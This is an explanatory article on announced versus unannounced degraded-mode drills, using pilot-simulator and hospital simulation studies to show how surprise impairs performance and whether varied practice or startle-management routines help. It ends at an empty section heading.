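# Announced and surprise drills for working without automation or AI

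## What is a degraded-mode drill, and what can it keep from its participants?

A degraded-mode drill is an exercise in which people keep a service going while a tool, display or automated function they normally rely on is missing or unreliable. Pilots hold such drills in flight simulators, hospital teams use mannequins, and software engineers deliberately break parts of their own systems. An organisation that has handed work to an AI system has the same reason to hold drills, since an outage, a supplier's decision or a legal order could make the system unavailable. Drills differ widely in how much participants know beforehand, and this largely determines how far a good result counts as evidence about a real failure.

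American air traffic control had a real failure of this kind on Friday 13 November 2026. A contractor in Arkansas was replacing copper wiring with fibre-optic cable when old network equipment became overloaded, and controllers' radar and radio began to cut in and out. According to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026), the trouble began shortly after 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. At 3:54 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, stopped all departures in the country. It lifted the order at 8:15. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and the controllers had to land them. In *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026), Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, compared the moment to driving down a highway as a row of error lights comes on across the dashboard. The controllers could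 tell that something was broken but did not know what, and they had to work it out while they landed the planes.

Every aircraft landed safely. Daniels, who argued in the same interview for spending more on controllers, concluded that controllers never fail when the equipment does. The landings are good evidence that people and procedures coped that afternoon, when the FAA had reduced the task by keeping all other aircraft on the ground. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone understood the fault, or how long the controllers could have continued under normal traffic.

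The controllers were working in degraded mode, which means operating with a normal tool, display or automated function missing or unreliable. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* that unstable radio frequencies affected as many as 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The gaps were intermittent, so the radios were unreliable rather than missing. An intermittent fault can be harder to handle than a complete one, which a controller soon recognises, because the controller has to keep doubting the radio even when it seems to work.

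A manual fallback is how people are supposed to keep working without the automation or AI. In January 2023, the system that sends safety notices to pilots broke down at 8:28 on a Tuesday evening, and the FAA switched to a telephone hotline. Fortune (2023) reported that the hotline kept departures moving overnight. Daytime traffic then overwhelmed it, and early on Wednesday the FAA grounded departing flights across the country. An hour-long drill of the hotline at midnight would not have shown that it couldn't handle daytime traffic.

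### Why a fallback needs practice at all

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people who once did a job by hand may be unable to do it when the automation fails. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. But physical skill fades without use, especially judgement of how much to correct and when. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring becomes an inexperienced operator again, and may set the process swinging around its target. Operators also struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. When they take over suddenly, they lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the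 process, but an abrupt failure leaves no time for this. Something has probably gone wrong with the process too, so the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge's paper draws its reasons from earlier work on process operators and does not measure how fast ability declines. A follow-up, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at published cases and found the same ironies in faster and more reliable technology, along with new ones in cloud computing. Because people chose which cases to report, these cases cannot show how common the problem is. The argument should still worry any organisation that counts on its experienced staff as the fallback. Bainbridge recorded a concern that the first generation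 of automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

### Announced is one thing, scripted is another

A drill is supposed to supply the missing practice, or to show that people can manage without it. Whether it does either depends on whether it is announced and whether it is scripted, two choices that organisers often treat as one. A drill is announced if participants know beforehand that it will take place. It is scripted if someone has fixed the events and expected responses in advance and the participants largely know them. In an unscripted drill, participants have to find out what has happened and decide what to do, even if the organisers have planned the opening event to the second.

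*Simulation in the clinical setting* (Posner, Clark and Grant, 2017) arranges hospital exercises along a single "expectation spectrum", from well-advertised sessions for a chosen group of staff to mock resuscitation calls that staff answer as if they were real. One spectrum is enough for the paper's purpose, but it doesn't separate whether staff know an exercise is coming from whether they know what it will involve. In one of the paper's examples, staff on an emergency department shift know that there will be an exercise that day but know nothing about the patient.

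| | Scripted | Unscripted |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | An instructor tells a pilot in a simulator that the aircraft will stall at a certain landmark. The pilot carries out a recovery practised earlier in the session. | Emergency staff know that a simulated patient will arrive during their shift, but not what will be wrong. They call in other teams as they would for a real patient. |
| Unannounced | A fire bell rings without notice. Office workers take the usual stairs to the usual meeting point. | Organisers bring a mannequin to a ward and call the resuscitation team without notice, for a case that the team has not rehearsed. |

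An unannounced fire drill may test people very little, because they already know what to do when the bell rings. An announced session can be more useful than it looks, because it can still keep what will happen secret. In 2017 Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested 20 airline pilots who had come to a simulator by appointment and had just practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots believed that the next part of the session was about illusions of motion. The experimenters asked them to climb once they passed an airfield and to notice how the climb felt. Shortly before the airfield, they also asked for a sickness rating on a scale down by the throttle levers, which drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments. Then the aircraft stalled. The pilots followed the recovery procedure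 less well in this surprise stall than when they met the same stall with full warning.

Bainbridge had already pointed out a further limit of scripts. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so operators must fill the gaps, and it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, but Bainbridge argued that it can present a rare event that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not, so that the trainee can practice general problem-solving strategies.

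### What organisers can hide

Handling a failure takes four kinds of skill. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose what it is, choose a response and carry it out. A fully scripted, announced drill tests only the last of these. Organisers bring in the others by withholding information, and they have at least six things to withhold:

1. The date. If staff do not know the day, they cannot revise the procedure the evening before, and managers cannot put their best people on the shift. The drill then tests whether whoever happens to be at work can carry out the fallback, with whatever equipment is really in the cupboard.
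2. The exact time. This tests noticing. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective watch for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happened. People who know that the fault will come at ten o'clock are not keeping that kind of watch.
3. The type of failure. This tests diagnosis, which was the controllers' problem in November 2026. Automatic control can make diagnosis harder, since it may go on compensating for a developing fault until the trend is beyond control. A briefing that names the broken system removes the whole task.
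4. The duration. People who know that the system will return in an hour can postpone the difficult work. If they do not know, they must choose between waiting and switching over, and then keep the fallback going for as long as it takes. The telephone hotline of 2023 failed on this point.
5. The right response. This tests choice. It requires a situation in which more than one course of action is reasonable, or in which the standard procedure does not fit.
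6. Whether the event is real. Participants who know that they are in an exercise may hold back from costly steps, such as waking a senior colleague or halting a service. Concealing the exercise tests whether they will take them.

The last item differs from the others because it requires organisers to mislead people about whether anyone is in danger, and it can pull staff away from real work. A drill that conceals all six things comes closest to a real failure, but if it goes badly, the organisers may not be able to tell whether staff missed the fault, misread it, or understood it but fumbled a procedure they had not used for two years. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A drill that hides one thing at a time tests less, but it makes the cause of a failure easier to identify.

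### Talking, acting and switching off

The form of the exercise limits what organisers can hide. In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people say what they would do. It costs little and can show that two departments each expect the other to make a phone call. It cannot test whether participants would notice a fault, because the facilitator describes it, and it hardly tests whether they could carry out their response. In a functional drill, people perform their actual tasks against simulated conditions, as the pilots did in the simulator. A live test removes or disables something in the working service. For air traffic control, a discussion exercise could be a meeting about radio failure, a functional drill could be a simulated sector with flickering radar, and a live test could be a deliberate cut to a working centre's link. Few people would want that live test done with passengers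 in the air. A functional drill can hide most of what a live test hides, although participants in a simulator always know they are in one.

A drill's purpose matters as much as its form. Some drills train people, and others audit a system by checking whether the staff on duty, their equipment and their procedures would work together. Posner and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented exercises about the same patient, a heavily pregnant woman who suddenly deteriorates after a car crash. In one, a group practises trauma care and teamwork in an unused part of the emergency department, with its own equipment cart and mock drugs, and the instructors say that no calls will go out to the rest of the hospital. In the other, the staff on shift use their own room and call the real trauma and obstetric teams. They get practice too, but they also discover that the obstetrician takes a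 long time to locate, the emergency caesarean tray is hard to find and the suction does not work.

Those last discoveries are latent safety threats, hidden faults in equipment, staffing or procedure that could harm someone in a real emergency. Posner and colleagues reserve the term "in situ simulation" for exercises that can uncover these threats, meaning those held in the real workplace with its own staff and equipment. Announced sessions there can find some of the faults, such as the broken suction, but cannot measure how long a team takes to arrive or who is free to come, because the team is already present. Unannounced sessions can measure both, though they may annoy staff by interrupting patient care.

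The article is a commentary based on its authors' experience, and it compares no outcomes. It ranks neither kind of session above the other, which seems right, because training is meant to build familiarity and familiarity makes an audit unreliable. It describes a real emergency caesarean at which a member of staff called out that everyone should do it the way they had in that morning's simulation. The training had succeeded, but the event couldn't show how the department would have managed without it. An organisation that reports an announced training session as proof of readiness has confused training with an audit.

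### Startle and surprise

Withholding information produces surprise, which people often confuse with startle. Startle is a fast, largely physical reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive, and it lasts until they make sense of it. Landman and colleagues point out that either can occur alone. Someone waiting for a scheduled alarm test may still jump when the siren sounds, even though they expected it. A clerk who finds that the figures on a screen stopped updating an hour ago is surprised but not startled.

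Startle and surprise also do different kinds of harm. Startle causes a burst of stress, which can disrupt both thinking and fine control of the hands. Surprise creates mental work, which Landman and colleagues explain with the idea of a frame, a set of linked knowledge and procedures that a person uses to interpret a situation. The pilots who were expecting an illusion had the wrong frame for a stall, and they had to replace it before the right procedure would come to mind. Stress makes a frame harder to replace, so a startled person may also stay surprised for longer.

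Real accidents are hard to classify as either startle or surprise. *Startle Reflex*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes surprise as common and startle as rare, and lists two crashes in which startle was considered a factor. In the first, over the Atlantic in 2009, ice briefly disabled an Airbus A330's airspeed readings, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The pilot only had to hold the aircraft's attitude steady, but pulled the nose up sharply, which a reflex could explain, and the aircraft stalled. In the second, over northern Sweden in 2016, one of a small jet's two main flight displays began to show false information. The other display was working and agreed with the standby instrument, but the crew did not identify the fault as a single failed system, and the aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after the first false reading. SKYbrary lists this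 crash under startle too, but much of what it describes is a failure to diagnose the fault, which is what surprise would produce.

For most offices, surprise is more relevant than startle, because software seldom makes a noise when it stops working or keeps running but returns worse answers. A siren would only startle participants, so organisers who want to reproduce such a failure have to change what participants expect, as the cover story about illusions did.

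## How much worse do people perform when a failure is unexpected?

Airline pilots who met a stall without warning took about twice as long to react as when they knew it was coming, and fewer than half as many began with the right control movement. These figures come from the 20 pilots whom Landman and colleagues misled with the story about illusions, in the most tightly controlled of a handful of flight simulator experiments. The other experiments mostly point the same way, but the researchers measured different things in different aircraft. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field for the FAA in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* and judged that a formal meta-analysis, which would pool the results into one estimate, was not possible.

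### How a wrong expectation gets in the way

A pilot in normal flight repeatedly looks at the instruments, works out what they mean, chooses an action, carries it out and looks again. Each cycle also tests a guess about what should happen next. Every result that fits the guess strengthens the frame through which the pilot is reading the situation, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) explains that frames serve to save effort. A pilot with the right frame knows where to look and what usually comes next, and can respond almost automatically.

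When what a pilot sees differs too much from what they expected, they have to work out why and either adjust their frame (their understanding of the situation) or replace it, which Landman calls reframing. People warned of the failure can do this in advance, so when it happens they only have to carry out the procedure.

Reframing takes deliberate thought, which is hard under stress. A stressed person's attention goes to whatever is most striking, and worry fills the limited working memory they reason with. They also tend to rely on intuition more than analysis, so they may choose a frame because they used it recently, even if it only partly fits. At worst, they lose the old frame without finding a new one and respond to signals one by one without understanding how they fit together. Discovering that one has misunderstood the situation is also stressful, so surprise can add to the stress that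 makes reframing hard.

The model has so many parts that it could explain almost any result, but researchers can test one of its predictions without staging an emergency. In two experiments in Landman's thesis, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, researchers misled participants about the aircraft's angle of bank and then asked them to level the wings. The false expectation led participants to misread the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude, and to move the controls the wrong way. They did so too quickly for startle or surprise to have overwhelmed them, and some took a considerable time to correct the mistake. This suggests that people can misread a working instrument without panicking if they are confident about what it will show.

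### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to every emergency when it matched the version they had practised. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

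The perfect score is more troubling than the rest of this result because an examiner who had watched only the training versions would have passed everyone and could not have told who would struggle later.

How much worse the pilots did is harder to determine. The release gives no error counts, and Landman and colleagues point out that Casner's team did not report a manipulation check, a test of whether the pilots were surprised. The researchers also changed two things at once, making the emergencies both unexpected and different from how they usually looked. Geven argued that ordinary drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. If so, the pilots may have made some of the errors because they had never learned this skill. They would have lacked it even with a warning that something was about to happen.

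### The same stall, with and without warning

Landman and colleagues removed that ambiguity by giving each pilot the same stall twice. Half the pilots flew the surprise version first and half flew the warned version first, so practice could not favour either. Both times, the simulator used a tailwind to cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and adjusted the trim to push the nose up, which none of the pilots noticed. In the warned version, the experimenters told the pilots that something would cause a stall when they crossed a landmark.

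Before the pilots entered the simulator, the experimenters misled them by giving them a questionnaire about their past experience of disorientation and telling them that this simulator was particularly good at reproducing it. All 20 pilots said afterwards that they had not expected a stall at that point. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their surprise at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the stall they had been warned about.

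The researchers then checked the flight data against four steps of the official recovery procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots performed each step correctly.

| Step | Warned | Surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle at least two seconds before any significant control input | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down, without a strong roll or rudder input at the same time | 16 | 6 |
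| Push down promptly and for long enough to stop the stall warning and not set it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help bring the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Performance declined most on pushing the nose down first, which restores the wings' lift. No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when warned, but the effect varied. Six pilots met the same number, while five met three fewer.

Average response time rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. Some of that increase came from distraction rather than reframing, because the experimenters had just asked the pilots to look down at the sickness scale, and a pilot who is looking away from the instruments will react late to almost anything. Landman and colleagues warn that this distraction probably affected all the flight measurements. It is less clear why glancing at a scale would make a pilot forget the trim, although a pilot who starts late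 may also hurry and skip steps. The experiment cannot fully separate surprise from distraction. Several pilots said the distraction was much like those they meet in real flying.

Every pilot recovered the aircraft, and none came near a critical safety limit. Once they began to recover from the surprise stall, they took about 22 seconds, compared with 23 when they had been warned, and they lost an average of 186 feet more altitude. Surprise therefore harmed how well pilots followed the procedure much more than it harmed the outcome, at least in a stall that left room for an imperfect recovery.

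The pilots didn't perform well even when they were warned. Four failed to lower the nose first, and half of the group mishandled the stall warning. They had received a 20-minute briefing and practiced eight recoveries, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not train anyone to full proficiency. Performance might have dropped less under surprise if the pilots had known the procedure thoroughly.

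The scores also depend on the researchers' threshold, which counted a roll input as strong only if it exceeded half of the maximum. Landman's thesis gives a harsher account, in which none of the 20 pilots held back from levelling the wings to give priority to lowering the nose, with or without warning. Both accounts can be right if the warned pilots rolled gently while they pushed down. A stricter threshold could have failed nearly everyone both times and hidden the difference.

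The pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise stall, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions. This fits wrong frames better than stress as an explanation. Startle could still have contributed, because the pilots rated the surprise stall as more startling and their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more. One pilot described having a different mental image of the task and needing to switch. Others said that believing a new phase of the experiment had begun took them out of "performance mode". In an announced drill, participants have good reason to stay in that mode until the drill ends.

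### A stall close to the ground

*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) reported a surprise test of 45 airline pilots, added to a study of simulator software. The researchers briefed the pilots on the stall recovery procedure, then told them that an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington was just for familiarisation. The pilots expected to break off the approach at 480 feet and climb away, but at 2,100 feet the simulator produced a 74-knot tailwind and the aircraft stalled.

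All 45 pilots agreed the event had surprised them, and all recovered. Only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot who followed the procedure banked less than 15 degrees and lost 610 feet. Another applied full thrust and raised the nose, then rocked the aircraft from side to side until it banked 73 degrees. He lost 1,700 feet in a scenario that began about 1,950 feet above the ground.

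We can't tell how much surprise contributed to only 10 of the 45 pilots following the procedure, because nobody in this experiment met the same stall with a warning. The procedure was also new. The older technique had stressed adding thrust and losing as little height as possible, which is roughly what the pilot who lost 1,700 feet tried to do. When the researchers later trained the same pilots on announced stalls, many were not proficient at their first attempt, though with instruction the average pilot reached the desired standard. Some of the 35 who departed from the procedure would probably have done so even with full warning. The result is still useful to organisations whose staff have read the fallback procedure but never performed it, because these pilots were in a similar position.

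Everyone recovered in both of these experiments, but surprise may do more than spoil technique. In Kinney and O'Hare's 2020 experiment with 22 pilots, which Diarra and colleagues summarise, 45.5 per cent of the pilots crashed or attempted to land on water when an engine failed without warning in the simulator. None crashed when they expected the failure. After a poor start, a pilot has fewer ways to recover from an engine failure in a light aircraft than from a stall in an airliner with both engines running, so the same kind of delay may do far more harm.

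Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, also studied why pilots did worse, recording their heart rate, pupil size and eye movements. When the engine failed unexpectedly, the pilots' gaze narrowed to part of the information in front of them. In the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested that they had not recognised what was happening. Pilots who performed badly were no more aroused than the others, which suggests that acute stress was not the main cause of the errors.

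### What a loud bang adds

Martin, Murray and Bates tested startle more directly, in an experiment they described in Flight Safety Foundation's *AeroSafety World* (2013) and in a 2016 journal paper. Eighteen pilots each flew two approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to decide at 200 feet whether to land, but the cloud was too low for them to see the runway by then, so they were supposed to climb away. On the first approach, a cargo fire bell rang at 240 feet, followed by a loud bang.

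Five pilots performed normally, six reacted slightly late and seven did very badly. Of those seven, two broke off the approach at once, three sank below 100 feet before climbing and two carried on and landed. The magazine article lists each pilot's lowest height. The 11 pilots who coped sank only about seven feet lower with the bang than without it, whereas the five who sank too far or landed went about 120 feet lower. An average would hide this difference, so an organisation that scored a drill by its average response would miss the pilots who did worst, who are the ones it most needs to find.

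The experiment probably overstates the effect of startle. The bang always came on the first approach, so the pilots may have flown the second one better because they had just practised it. A fire warning is also a good reason to land, and the two who landed may have done so because they reasoned badly about the fire rather than because the noise startled them. As Landman and colleagues point out, the pilots did not have to respond to a surprising event. They had to do what they would have done anyway, so the experiment tested startle with little reframing.

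Diarra and colleagues report that, in older laboratory work, people's simple reactions recovered within one to three seconds of a loud shock, but their ability to process information could suffer for 30 to 60 seconds. A minute of impaired thinking is dangerous at 240 feet but would hardly matter in most offices. A mistaken understanding of the situation has no such time limit, and someone may hold on to it until evidence forces them to give it up.

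To separate the two effects, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, asked 26 professional pilots to fly eight short scenarios each, alone, in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Two of the scenarios were uneventful. In the others:

- an engine failed;
- a wing flap stuck;
- cargo slid towards the tail;
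- lightning struck;
- the main display went black;
- a bird strike set off a false stall alarm.

The pilots also listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Slower clicks meant they had less attention to spare. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

Pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point in their startle rating, after allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect of its own, and neither affected how many digits the pilots got right. The event itself had a much larger effect. With startle and surprise held constant, pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly in the engine failure than in a normal take-off. The lightning strike got the highest startle ratings, but average response times were about the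 same as in the normal take-off because pilots slowed sharply at the flash and recovered within a few digits. When they had to struggle with the controls, they stayed slow for the whole measurement period of nearly half a minute.

This is good evidence that startle takes up some attention, though much less than handling the failure does. It is weaker evidence that surprise is harmless. The analysis compared pilots within the same scenario, so if an event surprised almost everyone, the effect of that surprise was counted as part of the scenario's effect. Pilots did respond more slowly in the more surprising scenarios, but there were only eight scenarios, and the more surprising ones also tended to be more startling. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to demand much reframing. This seems plausible, since a screen going black is surprising but easy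 to understand. The digit task also measured spare attention, not whether pilots chose the right response to the failure, which is where Landman and colleagues found that surprise did harm.

The pilots in this study also had unusually good reason to expect trouble. The researchers had defined startle and surprise for them beforehand, and after a scenario or two anyone would have been waiting for the next fault. Chen's team played extra blocks of digits at uneventful moments so that the pilots could not use the digits to predict a fault. The study was in effect an announced drill that hid the type and timing of the failure, which probably produces less surprise than a cover story does.

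Other recent findings are mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 flight simulation by Duchevet and colleagues that also found no distinct effect of surprise, and a 2025 laboratory study by Schwartz and colleagues in which startle did no harm and slightly improved performance on a hard task. The evidence on experience is mixed too. Pilots with more flight hours slowed down less in Chen's experiment, but Kinney found no significant difference in performance between students, intermediate pilots and experts, so an organisation should not assume that its experienced staff will be unaffected by surprise.

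### Why a simulator could mislead in either direction

Everyone in these experiments knew they were in a simulator and could not be hurt. Chen and colleagues think their pilots were probably less startled than pilots in real emergencies, and Landman and colleagues make a similar point about stress. If stress makes reframing harder, a real failure could impair performance more than the simulated ones did.

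The experiments may also exaggerate how much surprise harms performance. Researchers studying surprise choose events that will produce a lot of it. A tailwind of 75 knots in five seconds is extreme, and Landman and colleagues call their scenarios somewhat unrealistic and note that surprises in everyday flying are usually inconsequential. Pilots also flew alone in the Landman and Chen experiments, whereas an airliner has two pilots, and one might catch the other's error. But they might just as easily share the wrong expectation, because they sat through the same briefing and watched the same screens.

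The small samples are partly a result of the method. The misleading briefing about illusions works only once per pilot, because after the stall the pilot will suspect every later instruction. Each person therefore supplies only one surprising event, and the result could owe a good deal to chance. With 18 or 20 people, the direction of the effect can be clear while its size stays uncertain. The doubling of response time, in particular, comes from one stall, one distraction and one lightly trained group, so it isn't a reliable multiplier for a hospital or a bank. These experiments also don't establish whether better training would shrink the gap, which Landman later tested separately.

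## Does unpredictable training prepare people for real surprises?

Pilots who practise failures in an unpredictable order seem to handle an unexpected failure better than pilots who practise in a fixed order. In an experiment in Landman's thesis, nine of the 10 pilots who had unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the 10 who had predictable practice. This is good evidence that training can narrow the gap between how well pilots handle expected and unexpected failures, although it comes from a single session with 20 people.

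Airlines have put more effort into teaching pilots a short routine for the moments after any surprise, in which they calm down, look at what is happening, and then decide. Varied practice should give people better frames for understanding a failure, while a routine should give them enough time and attention to find the right frame under stress. Trainers can combine the two, but the evidence for each is quite different.

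### Mixing up the failures

Landman's pilots learned to handle uneven thrust in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. When one engine fails, the other swings the aircraft to one side and rolls it. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they cannot overcome full thrust from the remaining engine, so a pilot who adds power when starting to lose control makes things worse.

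Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs in about 30 minutes: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder fault, and four low passes with an engine failure. The researchers told the predictable group in advance what would fail and how to respond, and had them repeat the same exercise several times. They told the varied group only that something would go wrong, and explained each fault after the pilots had met it once. For this group, they also switched to a different kind of exercise every two runs and changed the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. The varied group flew 14 different versions of the exercises, and the predictable group flew four.

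During practice, the varied group generally took longer to name the fault, so an instructor who watched only the practice might have concluded that the predictable group was learning faster.

Landman then gave everyone a transfer test, which checks whether practised skills carry over to an unfamiliar situation. The pilots took off from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, the left engine faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to keep their speed up or come in steeply with little power, neither of which they had rehearsed. Reducing power on the left engine also helped, because it made the thrust more even.

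| In the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight in which pilots used uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| Average surprise, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average ease of understanding the faults, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

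Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four came down elsewhere and four lost control near the ground. Three pilots in that group added power when the ailerons stopped responding, the mistake that knowing the 80-knot limit should have prevented.

Varied practice helped pilots work out how the engine failure would affect the aircraft several minutes later, when they slowed down to land. It doesn't seem to have helped them notice the failure sooner, since the pilots who correctly named it took a little over 20 seconds on average in both groups.

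### Ruling out other explanations

The varied group might have done better for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as being better at handling the controls or more used to surprises. To check handling, the researchers had every pilot land in a crosswind with an announced rudder failure, once before practice and once after. Both groups improved, neither significantly more than the other. The groups also spent the same time flying and found the practice equally interesting.

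The researchers gave the pilots a different fault shortly before the main test to check for a general tolerance of surprise. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, with the error growing by one knot every second. Nothing in the practice runs had prepared either group for this. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

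That result supports Landman's explanation, but it also limits what we can expect from varied practice. Half an hour of practice with varied engine and rudder faults taught pilots to handle those kinds of faults but did not noticeably help them with a false airspeed reading. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit, but it gives no reason to assume there is one.

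### Why variation should help, and what remains unclear

Someone who repeats the same exercise can succeed by remembering the answer. If the wind, the timing and the side of the failure keep changing, the learner has to find the underlying rule instead. If the exercises also mix different kinds of problem, the learner must choose a method before using it. Mathematics teachers set mixed problems for the same reason, because pupils given a page of problems of one kind know which method to use before they read the question. Pilots who aren't told the fault in a briefing must also revise their understanding of the situation for themselves.

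The experiment changed all these things together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The schedule also gave the varied group a more specific advantage. In the surprise test, the right engine failed. The predictable group had practised flying on only after left-engine failures, because all their right-engine failures came in take-offs they were supposed to abandon. The varied group had practised flying on after failures on both sides. Two pilots in the predictable group used uneven throttle only in the wrong direction, which would fit a habit formed by practising with left-engine failures.

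Avoiding such habits is a benefit of variation, but a more modest one than a better grasp of principles, and an instructor could achieve it just by alternating sides. Chance events in practice may also explain some of the difference. Three pilots in the varied group lost roll control during practice, which may have been a memorable lesson, though the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

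The largest gap in the evidence is how long the advantage lasts. The pilots took the test in the same session as the practice, and nobody checked whether they still had the advantage a month later. An organisation may not need its manual fallback for a year after a drill, and Bainbridge argued that unused skill fades. The brief practice also did not make the pilots proficient.

### Choosing when the failure starts

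A drill can also mislead people about how a failure begins. When pilots practise recovering from a stall, instructors often ask them to slow the aircraft and continue past several alarms before recovering. Some training experts worry that this teaches pilots to respond late. Landman, Mol and colleagues, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, tested this concern with 40 pilots from one airline.

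Half the pilots flew into each practice stall themselves. The other half started with the simulator paused at the moment they needed to act, and had to recover as soon as it restarted. *Negative transfer of training*, a longer FAA-published report on the experiment, calls these methods "dynamic" and "freeze" training. Afterwards, every pilot faced an unexpected stall when a gust struck while they were looking away from the main display to adjust the autopilot.

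The dynamic group took 2.36 seconds to react on average, compared with 2.49 for the freeze group, but felt more rushed, which the researchers had not expected. On a scale from 0 to 100, the dynamic group's rating of time pressure rose from 47 in an announced stall before training to 66 in the surprise stall, while the freeze group's rating barely moved, from 52 to 53. One explanation is that the dynamic group had always chosen when a stall would begin, so a stall they hadn't started felt hurried, whereas the freeze group was used to being given a problem already under way.

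Dynamic training seemed to have a different advantage. Pilots in the dynamic group had felt each stall build up, and they may have been better at telling a real stall from something similar. In a recognition test, four pilots in the freeze group thought an aircraft was stalling when it was shaking from flying too fast. No one in the dynamic group made this mistake, but the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

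Landman, Mol and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and they describe the work as exploratory. The result on time pressure could therefore be due to chance. It also concerns how rushed the pilots felt, and those who felt rushed showed no clear loss of control. The study also doesn't confirm that unpredictable practice helps, because the researchers told the freeze group what stage of stall was coming and let them study the instruments first. The researchers recommend using both methods, with some sudden handovers that the trainee doesn't expect. This seems sensible for other kinds of work too. Staff could watch a system's output slowly get worse in one exercise and take over a half-finished task in another.

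### A routine for the first minute

Varied practice can cover only failures that someone thought to include, or similar ones, but a routine for managing surprise should work for any surprise. Chen and colleagues found that startle briefly slows people's thinking, so it also seems reasonable to give people something simple to do until they recover.

NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes one such routine, which NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, developed with the airline KLM for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It reuses three words that KLM pilots already knew from recovering an aircraft in an extreme position:

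- **Unload:** push back into the seat, breathe deeply, relax the muscles and check on the other pilot.
- **Roll:** say aloud what you see, hear, feel and smell, before deciding what it means.
- **Power:** think ahead, and ask whether information is missing or an assumption is wrong.

About 40 KLM pilots (44 in the results chapter, 40 in the summary) took a roughly three-hour course, split between a classroom and a simulator. Instructors scored 19 of them before any training and again at the end. The number who gathered information before interpreting it rose from 8 to 16, which was the only significant improvement. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

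The study had no untrained group for comparison. The first and last scenarios also differed. In one, the pilot's main screens went blank, and in the other, lightning froze a control panel. Some of the improvement could have come from an easier event or from an hour of warming up in the simulator. The course also told pilots to call out their observations, and the instructors then scored whether they did. This shows that pilots can learn the routine, but not that it leads to better decisions. Landman makes a similar criticism, pointing out that the pilots were not told to aim for the best decision or outcome.

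Immediately after the course, 28 of the 44 pilots said they would use the technique and another 11 said they probably would. NLR sent a questionnaire two months later, and 18 pilots answered. Half of them had met a startling or surprising event since the course, but only one had used the technique to control their emotions. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. NLR suggests that one short session was not enough, and it didn't help that the other pilot in the cockpit had usually not taken the course.

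### Do the routines improve flying?

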